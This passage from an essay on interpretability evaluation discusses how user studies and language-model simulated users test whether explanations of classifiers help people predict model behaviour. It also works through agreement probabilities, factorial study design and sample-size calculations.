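The 7-point difference between HI-Concept and Polyjuice is weaker evidence about concepts because the two explanations differ in scope and length as well as in unit. Polyjuice scores the words of one article, while HI-Concept highlights words in that article and adds keywords that apply to the whole collection.

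### Language models as simulated users

Studies with people are slow and expensive, and most of the studies above used models that are now old. Recent work often evaluates the explanations that language models write about their own answers, and some of it uses other language models as participants.

*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) compares how well two kinds of explanation help to predict a model's answer to an altered question. One kind puts the importance scores of input features into sentences, and the other consists of reasons that the model writes itself. In their summary of this line of research, Poché and colleagues report that the model-written reasons gave substantially stronger clues to the model's behaviour.

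Both kinds of explanation concern a single answer, so this comparison keeps the scope fixed and changes the unit. It does not test concepts in the sense used here, because a written reason is not a direction in the model's activations. Still, it suggests that importance scores leave out something useful, since a written reason can include facts that are not in the input and that may also apply to the altered question.

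The extra facts also create a difficulty. They can help a participant answer the question correctly, and this alone makes the participant agree more often with a model that is usually right. Suppose that each question has two possible answers, that the model is right with probability m, that the participant is right with probability s, and that their mistakes are independent. They then agree with probability

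sm + (1 − s)(1 − m)

If the model is right 80% of the time and the participant 70%, they agree on 62% of the questions. If the facts in the explanation raise the participant's own accuracy to 90%, they agree on 74%. Agreement rises by 12 percentage points, although the participant has learned nothing about the model.

Poché and colleagues' tests on film reviews suggest that simulated users may be especially prone to ignoring explanations. If a simulated user ignores them, we cannot use its score to judge how good they are. A person might have used the same explanations to predict the classifier's mistakes.

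Giving people and language models the same task is one way to find out when simulated users are a reasonable substitute for people. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* has both predict a model's answers to altered questions, with and without the model's explanations. It also compares several ways of altering the questions. The method matters because an answer is easy to predict if the edit obviously doesn't change it, and the original explanation is irrelevant if the edit changes the subject.

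The type of task also matters. Poché and colleagues cite 2025 work in which explanations helped more with tasks that depend on skill than with those that depend on knowledge. This makes sense if an explanation reveals a procedure the model reuses. An explanation of how a model answered one factual question is unlikely to show which others it would answer correctly.

### Editing an input to change the output

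Participants can also show that they understand a model by making it change its output. *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021) gave crowd workers such a task, using classifiers trained to detect fake hotel reviews. Participants first guessed whether the classifier had called a review fake or genuine, then edited the review to make the classifier less confident in its prediction.

During training, the screen highlighted the words an attribution method scored as important and showed the classifier's confidence after each edit. In the example screen, the classifier had labelled a review as fake, and the participant's best attempt so far had lowered its confidence by 1.3%, to 96.8%.

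Editing is a more demanding test than choosing between two labels, because random guesses are right half the time but random edits are unlikely to lower a classifier's confidence much. How far the confidence falls also shows how well a person understands the classifier.

People can predict most of a classifier's labels for film reviews just by reading the reviews. This is less of a problem when the classifier detects fake hotel reviews. Most readers probably have only a vague idea of what distinguishes a fake hotel review from a real one, so they depend more on what they have learned about the classifier.

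The example also shows how people can turn word scores into concepts themselves. The highlighted words included "My" and "family", and the paper suggests that fake reviews might tend to mention such outside matters instead of details about the hotel. This is a general claim about a theme, based on two words in one review.

A participant could test this idea by replacing "my family" with "some colleagues from work". If the classifier responds to anything unrelated to the hotel, its confidence should stay high, because colleagues are as unrelated to the hotel as family is. If it responds only to the words "my" and "family", its confidence should fall. Word highlights cannot distinguish these two possibilities, but a correct concept explanation would.

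People who see how each edit changes the live confidence display can learn a lot by trial and error, without any highlights. To measure what the highlights add, researchers have to compare participants who see both highlights and confidence with a control group that sees only confidence, and then test both groups on new reviews without highlights.

### Telling scope and unit apart

To find out whether people benefit from global explanations, from concepts or from both, an experiment needs to vary the two separately. With film reviews, one could divide participants into four groups, let them study explanations of some reviews, take the explanations away, and ask them to predict the classifier's labels for new reviews. The results might look like this:

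| | Word scores | Concepts |
|---|---|---|
| **Local explanations** | 60% | 64% |
| **Global explanations** | 70% | 74% |

These invented numbers show why comparing only local word scores with global concepts can mislead. The two groups differ by 14 percentage points, and someone who ran only those groups might credit the difference to concepts. The results from all four groups show that concepts account for 4 points and global scope for 10.

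The results could just as easily show that concepts work better than words, or that concepts help only in global explanations. In the second case, it would be wrong to report a single effect for scope, or for whether the explanation uses words or concepts, because each effect would depend on the other factor.

Small differences require large studies. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d between two groups at the usual 5% level, each group needs about

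n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × p(1 − p) / d²

independent answers, where p is the average share of correct predictions. If p is 0.65, a difference of 10 points requires about 360 answers per group, and a difference of 4 points requires about 2,200. Since answers from the same person are not independent, the real requirements are higher. By the same formula, 200 answers per condition, as in the study of HI-Concept, are enough to reliably detect only a difference of about 12 points.

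The explanations should also be of similar length. Five concepts with ten keywords each contain 50 words, so comparing them with a list of five important words would change both the amount of information and the unit of explanation. For a fair comparison, a study might give both groups of participants 50 words and sort the words into concepts for only one group, which would directly test whether grouping helps.

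Half of the test reviews should be ones the classifier gets wrong, as in the tests by Poché and colleagues, so that people cannot do well just by judging the reviews themselves.

A study of image classifiers by Fel and colleagues, in which every explanation used concepts, provides some evidence about scope. Adding local heatmaps to global concepts clearly helped people in only one of the three tasks. This comparison does not show whether the heatmaps or the global concepts are better alone.
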